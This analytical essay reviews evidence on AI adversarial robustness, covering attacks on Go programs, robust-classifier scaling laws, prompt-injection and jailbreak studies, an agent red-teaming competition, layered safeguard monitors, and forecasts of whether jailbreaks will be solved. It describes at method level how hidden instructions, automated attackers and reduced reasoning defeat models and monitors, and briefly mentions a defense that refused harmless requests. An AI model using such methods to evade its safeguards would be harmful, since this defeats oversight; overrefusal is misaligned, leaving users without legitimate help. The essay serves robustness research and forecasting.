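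### Superhuman Go programs

Programs that play the board game Go are the clearest case of capability without robustness. In 2023 Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, a leading Go program that plays far better than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games by leading KataGo into serious blunders, although it was not a good Go player by ordinary standards. Human experts learned to win the same way.

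A follow-up study, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), tested whether defenders could fix this. Go should be one of the easiest places to succeed, because KataGo already plays much better than people, the game is inherently adversarial, and a player gives up nothing by being hard to exploit. The researchers tried training KataGo on positions from the known exploit, training attackers and defenders in alternating rounds, and replacing the program's network with a different type. Some of these defenses stopped the original attack, but none withstood newly trained attackers. One attacker overcame a defense with a slight variant of its old strategy, after extra training that took only 8% of the computing power used for that defense.

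KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, so it faced a strong opponent throughout its training, but one that probably had the same blind spots. The Go results show that enough skill doesn't always bring robustness. They are weaker evidence about deployed systems, because the attackers could practice against KataGo as long as they liked, which a company can try to prevent.

### Scaling laws for image classifiers

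A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how a model's performance changes with its size, training data or training compute. The main studies of robust image classifiers are from 2023 and 2024. They are now old, although the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has had no new record since.

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10. (Debenedetti later led the work on CaMeL.) They took the best network at each level of computing power and fitted a curve:

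robust accuracy = *C* × (training compute)^0.01

With an exponent that small, ten times the computing power multiplies accuracy by only 10^0.01, or about 1.023, which would raise their best network from 60.1% to about 61.5%. Networks that also trained on synthetic images improved considerably faster with scale. The group could not fully reproduce an earlier result, getting 59.9% from a recipe whose designers had reported 63.6%. By the fitted curve, closing that gap through scale alone would take more than a hundred times the computing power, so apparently minor details of training could matter more than scale.

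The current record-holder came from a larger study, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They varied the number of parameters (*N*), the number of training pictures (*D*) and the quality of the synthetic pictures. With perfect synthetic data, their formula for the loss under attack is

*L* = *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β* + *E*

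*A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are constants fitted to the training runs. The first two terms shrink toward zero as the network and the data grow, but *E* stays the same. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that this remaining loss corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

The formula indicated that the previous record-holder had too many parameters for the computing power used to train it. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained on more data with the same computing power, scored about one percentage point higher. Bubeck and Sellke's theory attributes poor robustness partly to networks that are too small, but when computing power is fixed, a larger network has to be trained on less data. Using more computing power raised the record to 73.71%.

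Scaling current methods much further looks impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Their record-setting model needed somewhat more than 10^21, so the estimate extrapolates by a factor of up to a billion. The exact figure is therefore unreliable, but it suggests that scale alone won't close the gap with current methods. A more efficient training method would lower the estimate.

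Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled the best network and on average named about 64% of them correctly. If people would have named all the other pictures correctly, their overall score would be 90.46%, close to the plateau in the formula. The attack had apparently changed what people saw in 727 of the pictures, sometimes producing a clear image of a different animal or object. The usual assumption that a change of 8/255 leaves the correct label intact is therefore wrong for some attacks on very robust networks, and fooling such a network may require changes that also mislead people.

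Some of the failures counted on the leaderboard therefore come from a flaw in the test. But without those 727 pictures, the network would score 79.5% and people up to 96.5%, so the gap remains about 17 points. The human scores are rough because only three people took the test, all from the research team.

Scale has helped with larger photographs too, when developers combined it with adversarial training. A 2024 project called AdvXL used about 5 billion training examples and a network with about a billion parameters to reach 71% robust accuracy on ImageNet, over ten points better than earlier work. However, the attacker could change each pixel by only 4/255 of its full range.

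### Larger language models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic study of how a language model's size affects its robustness, but it is now dated, since its largest model had 14 billion parameters. The study mostly used models that sort text into two categories, such as spam and ordinary email, because it is easy to check whether an attack on such a model has worked.

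Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not others. Among models that judged movie reviews, an attack worked almost every time on the smallest but less than 20% of the time on one about a thousand times larger. In spam detection, a model with over 50 times as many parameters as another was easier to fool. When models had to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference. In 2024, other researchers found that models that had used more computing power in their initial training tended to do worse on jailbreak tests.

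Adversarial training worked much more reliably. On several tasks, five rounds of it cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to below 20%. Larger models learned from fewer attacked examples, although each example took more computing power. They also resisted the attack better when the attacker's text appeared in a slightly different place than in training, but no model resisted it reliably when the text moved to the beginning.

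Howe and colleagues also compared the computing power needed for attack and defense. At every model size studied, when a defender doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, attackers could keep fooling the model 2% of the time by less than doubling theirs. Attackers would therefore win a race in which both sides kept doubling. But for any given amount of computing power used on defense, larger models took more computing power to attack. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more computing power than defending it.

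This is the best argument that scale could eventually favor defenders, but it depends on developers continuing adversarial training as models grow. It also extrapolates from small classifiers that faced known kinds of attack to chatbots whose attackers keep inventing new ones.

### Longer reasoning

Developers can also let a finished model use more computing power when it answers. *Reasoning models* write out intermediate steps before they reply, and longer reasoning usually improves their answers. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether longer reasoning also made two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. The models were given no adversarial training for the tests.

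On tasks with clear rules, longer reasoning often made models much harder to attack. In one test, the model answered a question using a web page that contained hidden instructions. With enough reasoning, the attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings. The rate also tended toward zero on arithmetic problems where the attacker tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer.

Longer reasoning did little against an automated attacker seeking harmful information, which succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attributed this to ambiguity, because the attacker could remove the obvious signs of bad intent until the answer no longer clearly broke any rule. Similarly, a homework tutor with more time to think will be better at following a rule never to give the final answer, but the extra time will help less if the rule doesn't say whether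 a nearly identical worked example is allowed.

They also had 40 human red-teamers attack o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using:

| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of attacks developed at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Attackers had to do roughly twice as much work at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest. This gain required no safety training designed for these attacks, but it is small compared with the 40-fold increase that AISI measured between two systems. The red-teamers stopped at 20 successful attacks per level, so the differences among the middle levels may be due to chance. Reasoning also creates a new weakness, because attackers can try to make the model think less, though developers can watch for unusually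 short reasoning.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) later tested 12 open-source reasoning models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* and found similar limits. Raising QwQ-32B's reasoning budget from 100 to 16,000 tokens increased the share of injected instructions it ignored from about 35% to 75%. The prompts had explicitly told the models to ignore such instructions, so longer reasoning mainly helped them follow a rule they already had. It made little difference to how they handled harmful requests.

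The benefit can reverse if attackers can read the reasoning, because every extra token is another chance to reveal something they want. If each token independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, the overall chance would be about 1% for 100 tokens and about 80% for 16,000. In the injection test, one model's reasoning was free of unwanted content about 90% of the time when it was short and less than 20% when it was long. Wu and colleagues warn that the practical risk depends on the attacker's goal, because such content isn't enough for an attacker who needs the model to act on it.

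Other evidence suggests that extra computation builds on robustness from training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports experiments on models that process both text and images. Extra computation while answering clearly helped a model that had trained on attacked inputs throughout its development. It gave little protection to a model with only light adversarial training of this kind, unless the attacker was limited to smaller changes, in which case even a model with no adversarial training benefited. The researchers' explanation is that extra computation helps most when the attacked input resembles something from the model's training.

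### The agent competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the largest direct comparison of capability and robustness, drawn from a public competition that Gray Swan and AISI ran in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking AI agents built on 22 leading models. The organizers wrote 44 scenarios, such as an assistant with access to medical records, and gave the agents simulated tools and rules to follow. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 succeeded. Instructions hidden in outside material worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

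The organizers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. A single attempt made models break the rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. Within 10 to 100 attempts, most models had failed in nearly every scenario.

More capable models did only slightly better. The organizers measured capability with GPQA science questions, and a summary of Davies's talk gives the correlation with robustness as *R*² = 0.097. Capability therefore accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. With about 20 models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong nearly one time in five.

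Comparisons between individual models also show that robustness does not reliably increase with capability. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable, but one was much easier to attack. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not correspondingly more robust. Longer reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly harder to attack but made almost no difference for o3-mini.

The competition can't rule out an effect of capability. All 22 models were fairly capable, and a narrow range makes any relationship harder to see. Their developers had also put different amounts of work into safety, which could hide an effect of capability or create a false one. But a large effect should still have been visible, and Davies contrasts the weak trend with the 40-fold increase in the time his team needed to break a system. He recalls that when he entered the field, people thought models might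 become hard to jailbreak once they were smart enough to understand the situation, but he has not seen evidence that this has been the main cause of progress. He credits companies' targeted investment in measures such as separate classifiers and extra training, which would also explain why one model can be robust in biology and weak elsewhere.

### GPT-5.6 with and without its safeguards

GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful case because OpenAI tested the model both on its own and inside the full system. Sol was clearly more capable than GPT-5.5. In AISI's tests it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. But without its safeguards it resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5, and on biology the model by itself did slightly worse:

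| Biology test, model alone | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to the most dangerous requests | 90.0% | 96.1% | 95.8% | 94.3% |
| Safe answers to dual-use requests | 92.1% | 95.5% | 92.6% | 91.1% |
| Harmless requests not refused | 84.8% | 69.6% | 91.7% | 98.9% |

The last row shows that Sol was much less likely than GPT-5.5 to refuse harmless requests. The slight loss of safety may therefore be a side effect of making the model more useful, rather than a sign that capability makes models less safe. The two smaller versions of GPT-5.6 did as well as Sol or slightly better on both kinds of risky request, so capability made little difference within the family either.

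OpenAI drew the test requests from synthetic data, red-teaming and real use, so these percentages don't measure how well Sol would resist an attacker who kept adapting.

Most of the added protection came from outside the model's own training. The new classifiers that monitor Sol's internal activity can pause an answer while another check determines whether it is harmful, and a separate reasoning model reviews suspicious conversations. Together, the cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more than before. For biology, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous material in a deliberately difficult test. If the model gives unsafe answers to 5.7% of severe requests and the monitor independently misses 5.2% of those answers, both layers fail on about 0.3% of severe requests. The real failure rate under attack could be much higher, because the two figures come from different tests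 and attackers look for requests that defeat both layers, as AISI did with its cyber jailbreaks.

A model's own resistance can improve quickly when a developer works on it. After OpenAI trained Sol against GPT-Red, Sol resisted prompt injection much better than GPT-5.4. Astra, for which OpenAI concentrated on the model itself, then refused far more adversarial requests. Astra was also more capable than Sol, so its results alone can't separate the effects of training and capability. But OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6 models also refused far more attacks than their predecessors, which suggests training was the main cause.

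Capability may still help indirectly by making robustness easier to build. GPT-Red is a language model, and a more capable one might find more of a system's weaknesses before release. Attackers can use more capable models too, so defenders benefit only if they search earlier or more thoroughly than attackers do and then train on what they find.

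## How far the record should move a forecast

Since robustness has mostly come from deliberate work, its future depends on how hard developers work at it and how attackers respond. No scaling law predicts either, so a forecaster has to rely on history. Thirteen years of successful attacks favor the software trajectory only to the extent that they would be unlikely on the engineered-systems trajectory. If most technologies that ended up safe were still dangerous after thirteen years, the attacks are weak evidence for the software trajectory.

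### An illustrative calculation

Bayes's rule gives the size of the update:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence on the software trajectory / probability of the evidence on the engineered-systems trajectory)

A smoke alarm that goes off in every fire, but also whenever anyone makes toast, is weak evidence of a fire because it is likely to go off whether or not there is one.

The numbers in this example are guesses, chosen to show how the reasoning works. A forecaster starts at even odds, 1 to 1. The first piece of evidence is that attackers still succeed after all this time. If that had a probability of 0.95 on the software trajectory and 0.5 on the other, the odds rise to 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, or about 66% for software. The second piece of evidence is that attacks on the best-defended systems take more effort than they used to. If that is half as likely on the software trajectory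 as on the other, the odds fall to 0.95, or about 49%, almost exactly where they started.

If early persistence had a probability of only 0.1 in a technology on its way to becoming safe, the same evidence would give about 83%.

| Probability of early persistence on the engineered-systems trajectory | Odds after persistence | Odds after rising costs | Probability of the software trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
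| 0.1 | 9.5 | 4.75 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.95 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 1.06 | 0.53 | 35% |

Two people can agree on every fact about jailbreaks and still make very different forecasts about AI safety, because they disagree about the history of other technologies.

The factor of one half for attacks getting harder is also disputable. Android and web browsers became much harder to attack while staying on the software trajectory, so attacks may be nearly as likely to get harder on that trajectory as on any other. With a factor of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the middle row is 60%. Multiplying the two factors also assumes that, on a given trajectory, neither piece of evidence makes the other more likely. This isn't quite true, because AISI can only time a successful jailbreak if it finds one.

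A single forecast for "AI" also hides differences between closed and open-weight models. The evidence of rising costs comes mainly from closed models, and in 2026 low-skill attacks still worked almost every time on a leading open-weight model. Suppose rising costs had a probability of 0.4 on the software trajectory and 0.8 on the other, which keeps the ratio at one half. Then *not* seeing them has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, which triples the odds of the software trajectory. In the middle row, a forecaster who considers only open-weight models would end at 5.7 to 1, or 85%.

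### Aviation's first decades

Aviation is an obvious case for checking the most important number in the forecast. The Wright brothers made the first powered flight in 1903, and an airplane crash first killed a passenger in 1908. The United States had no federal law on aviation safety until 1926. As late as 1954, two Comets, the first model of jet airliner in service, broke up in flight because of metal fatigue.

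In 1916, 13 years after the first flight, nobody could have called flying safe. Counting AI's years from 2004, by which time researchers had fooled spam filters, gives 22 years. The equivalent year in aviation is 1925, still a year before the federal law. Judging by aviation alone, even a technology that later becomes very safe is close to certain to have persistent problems early on. That would put the forecaster in the bottom row of the table.

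Experience may be a fairer measure than years, however. Researchers have written thousands of papers about adversarial examples, and far more people use chatbots than used aircraft in 1916. If safety comes from experience, AI has had more of it than its age implies, and the persistence of attacks is more surprising. Early aircraft designers also didn't face an opponent who studied each repair. A value between 0.5 and 0.9 seems reasonable, though one technology isn't enough to determine it precisely.

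Using a success story to estimate this number is legitimate, because the number depends on how technologies that became safe looked early on. Success stories alone would not be a legitimate basis for the starting odds, which should also reflect technologies that people abandoned before they became safe, such as the hydrogen-filled passenger airship.

For forecasting AI safety, the trend in how hard AI systems are to attack is more informative than the fact that attacks still work. Similarly, someone forecasting the future of aviation in 1925 would have learned more from deaths per mile flown than from whether people were still dying.

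### Why the broken defenses count for less than their number

Counting every broken defense as independent evidence would lead to more confidence than anyone should have about the future of a technology. Suppose each failure were twice as likely on the software trajectory. The twelve language-model defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke would then multiply the odds of that trajectory by 2¹², or 4,096. Adding the 30 image defenses that failed in the three earlier studies would raise the factor above four trillion.

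The calculation goes wrong because the failures share causes. Designers relied on a few ideas and made the same mistake of testing against weak attacks. Carlini co-wrote all four studies, and the attackers chose which defenses to include. Once a forecaster knows that the first few defenses failed for these reasons, the next failure adds little evidence.

The possibility of a shared flaw limits how far these failures can move a forecast. Suppose that even on the engineered-systems trajectory, there was a 40% chance that a young field's defenses would all share a fatal flaw. The probability that every defense fails is then at least 0.4 on that trajectory, and at most 1 on the other. Together, the failures can therefore multiply the odds of the other trajectory relative to the engineered-systems one by at most 1/0.4 = 2.5, however many defenses failed.

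AISI's unbroken run has a similar weakness as evidence, because the same team carries its methods from one system to the next and developers build those systems in broadly similar ways. GAO's investigators, Amazon's researchers and competition participants have also succeeded, so jailbreaks don't depend on the skill of one unusual team. But all these successes could still reflect a flaw that the current generation of models shares and that a different design would remove.

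The same discount applies to evidence for optimism. FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol combined only 67 techniques, so their failure is much weaker evidence of robustness than 1,500 independent failures would be. Anthropic and OpenAI also rely on similar layers of classifiers, so one new idea might defeat both companies' defenses.

By now, a defense that withstands skilled attackers is more informative than another that fails, because broken defenses would be common whether AI safety was going to turn out well or badly. The adversarially trained image classifiers that kept most of their measured robustness through years of new attacks therefore deserve more weight than their small number suggests.

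### Whether a break exists and what it costs

Much of the argument between optimists and pessimists comes from using two different measures: whether any successful attack exists, and how much time, money or skill it takes to find and use one. There can always be a successful attack, even if the effort required rises a thousandfold.

The suspension of Fable 5 illustrates the difference between finding a bypass and carrying out a whole attack. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, noted that Anthropic still claimed nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Claude Mythos. The company classed the bypass that had prompted the government's action as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The existence of a bypass was enough for officials to act. But if Anthropic was right that it was narrow, an attacker would have needed further bypasses for other tasks, so a whole cyberattack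 would still have taken considerable effort.

Traders had argued over the same distinction two years earlier, in the comments on John David Pressman's *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle by the end of 2024?* (2024), a question on the play-money prediction site Manifold. One suggested that companies could simply ban anyone who tried to jailbreak a model. Another replied that people in AI safety usually reject such solutions because a single success might give an attacker information powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. The second trader disliked this framing but thought it reasonable to judge defenses by that scenario, since jailbreaks mattered mostly there.

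Which measure to use depends on the harm. If one success could cause a disaster, whether a working attack exists matters most, although success is still less likely in any given year if the attack takes more effort. For fraud, or for helping mediocre hackers, the damage grows with the number of people who succeed, so the effort required is the better measure.

### How many attackers a higher price stops

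AISI measured a 42-fold increase between two systems, from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Estimating how many attackers that would deter requires a model, because AISI does not estimate attackers' budgets and warns that its trends report should not be read as a forecast.

A common assumption for quantities such as wealth is a *power law*, in which a few people have vastly more than the rest. If attackers' budgets follow one, and the cost of an attack rises by a factor of *r*, the share of the original attackers who can still afford it is

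*r*^(−*a*)

The exponent *a* describes how quickly large budgets become rare. With *a* = 1, doubling the cost halves the number of attackers. With *a* = 0.5, large budgets are more common, and the cost has to quadruple to have the same effect. If the cost rose 42-fold, then of 1,000 people who could have broken the earlier system, about 24 could still afford to attack with *a* = 1, and about 154 with *a* = 0.5.

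Attackers can also become cheaper to employ. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) had language models try to jailbreak other language models in more than 600 pairings and found that more capable models were better attackers. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini et al., 2025) measured how many published defenses against adversarial examples a model could break by itself. On defenses rewritten as tidy exercises, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the newer Opus 4 did about equally well, breaking 75% and 79%. On the researchers' messier original code, Sonnet 3.5 broke 13% and Opus 4 broke 30%. Both models are now old, and Opus 4 still left most of the original defenses for people to break, but breaking any of them used to require a specialist.

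Suppose automation makes attacks ten times cheaper, leaving a net 4.2-fold rise in cost, and four times as many people want to attack, perhaps because the models have become more useful to criminals.

| Attackers who can afford a jailbreak (1,000 originally) | Exponent 1 | Exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost rises 42-fold | 24 | 154 |
| Automation then cuts the cost tenfold | 238 | 488 |
| Four times as many people also want to attack | 952 | 1,952 |

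In the first column, the gain has almost disappeared. In the second, more people can break the new system than could break the old one, even though a jailbreak still costs 4.2 times as much. More valuable targets would have a similar effect by raising attackers' budgets, because a tenfold increase in everyone's budget lets as many people break the system as a tenfold cut in the price of a jailbreak.

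Attackers can share jailbreaks, which the table doesn't account for. Suppose 24 people can still find one, and each has an independent 5% chance of publishing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. With 154 people it is nearly certain. Everyone else can then copy the attack with almost no effort until the developer blocks it. A forecast based on the effort attacks require therefore needs an estimate of how quickly developers block published attacks, as well as how long an expert needs to invent one.

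This reasoning depends on a guess about attackers' budgets. Skill is also harder to buy than computing time, so a rise in the expert hours an attack requires may exclude more novices than a model based only on money would predict. Still, attacks can become much more expensive while the number of successful attackers falls little or not at all, and reports of expert hours alone aren't enough to tell whether that number has fallen.

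### How earlier forecasts of robustness turned out

Another check is to see how well people have predicted robustness before. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best results that AI systems would achieve on four tests by the end of June in each of the next four years. One of the tests was robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first results came in a year later:

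| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Multiple-choice exams in many subjects (MMLU) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Robustness was the only test on which AI did worse than forecasters had expected. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly and safety properties slowly. However, the result was less than four percentage points below the forecast and fell inside the forecasters' 90% range, while the results for mathematics and exams fell outside theirs. RobustBench lists no model at the predicted level until 2023.

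The following year's review, Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), graded only mathematics and exams, which he called the most notable of the four tests, and did not score robustness. It ranked Hypermind's forecasters last among the groups it compared, mainly because they had again underestimated progress on exams. Their optimism about robustness is therefore harder to attribute to a general habit of overestimating progress.

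A longer-range forecast has fared no better so far. Metaculus' *When will image recognition be made robust against unrestricted adversaries?* (2019) concerns attackers who don't have to keep their changes small. Its 78 forecasters gave a median date of September 21, 2026, with a one-in-four chance that it would happen before mid-August 2024. The question was still open in June 2026. By contrast, Metaculus users predicted 87% for ordinary accuracy on ImageNet in January 2022, in *What will the state-of-the-art performance on image classification on ImageNet be*, and the result was 88.3%.

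Pressman's market was based on a prediction by Davidad, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, who said publicly in 2024 that he expected jailbreaks to be solved by the end of the year. Circuit breakers had persuaded him. This defense disrupts a model's internal activity when the model starts to produce something harmful. Early on, Dan Hendrycks reported that three models built partly on this method remained unbroken in a competition with about 500 registrants. A commenter objected that models of this family, called Cygnet, also refused harmless requests, such as one for instructions on growing roses.

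Pressman's test for "solved" was whether three well-informed and balanced experts would say so in public. By mid-December 2024, traders put the chance at 4%. Circuit breakers were later among the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke. Skeptics had also found the evidence hard to interpret. In *Fabien's Shortform*, Fabien, a researcher who had voiced doubts about the method, judged those doubts reasonable given what he knew at the time, but now gave Cygnet a better chance of being "real" than he once had.

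A later Manifold question from a set that Carlini wrote, *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking and "prompt injection" attacks*, requires a leading open-weight model to hold up about as well as Linux or Chrome does today, with no research papers showing how to break it after it has been out for a while. In September 2025 traders gave this a 22% chance of happening by January 2026, 51% by January 2027 and 83% by January 2030. Only seven people had traded, so the prices mean little as a consensus. The open-weight models that researchers tested in 2026 fell far short of the question's standard.

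These forecasts erred in the same direction, so a forecaster should move any predicted date for "solving" robustness later, but only modestly. There are only a few cases, and several depend on the same failure to find a general defense, so, like the broken defenses, they are not independent evidence.

Pessimists also have reason to be cautious about their own certainty. Carlini (2025) reports in *AI forecasting retrospective* that he asked readers for 90% confidence intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. On a question about programming contests, the intervals were so narrow and scattered that at most half of them could turn out right, even though anyone could have entered a range from 0 to 100. He found similar overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AGI soon and among those who expected nothing useful.

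Recent expert predictions about jailbreaks are harder to score. Davies expected more complex attacks, and AISI expected more jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither gave a number of hours or a deadline, and an optimist could accept both predictions. If optimists and pessimists each forecast how long an outside team with an ordinary account will need to break the leading model in a given month, they would disagree about something they could later check.
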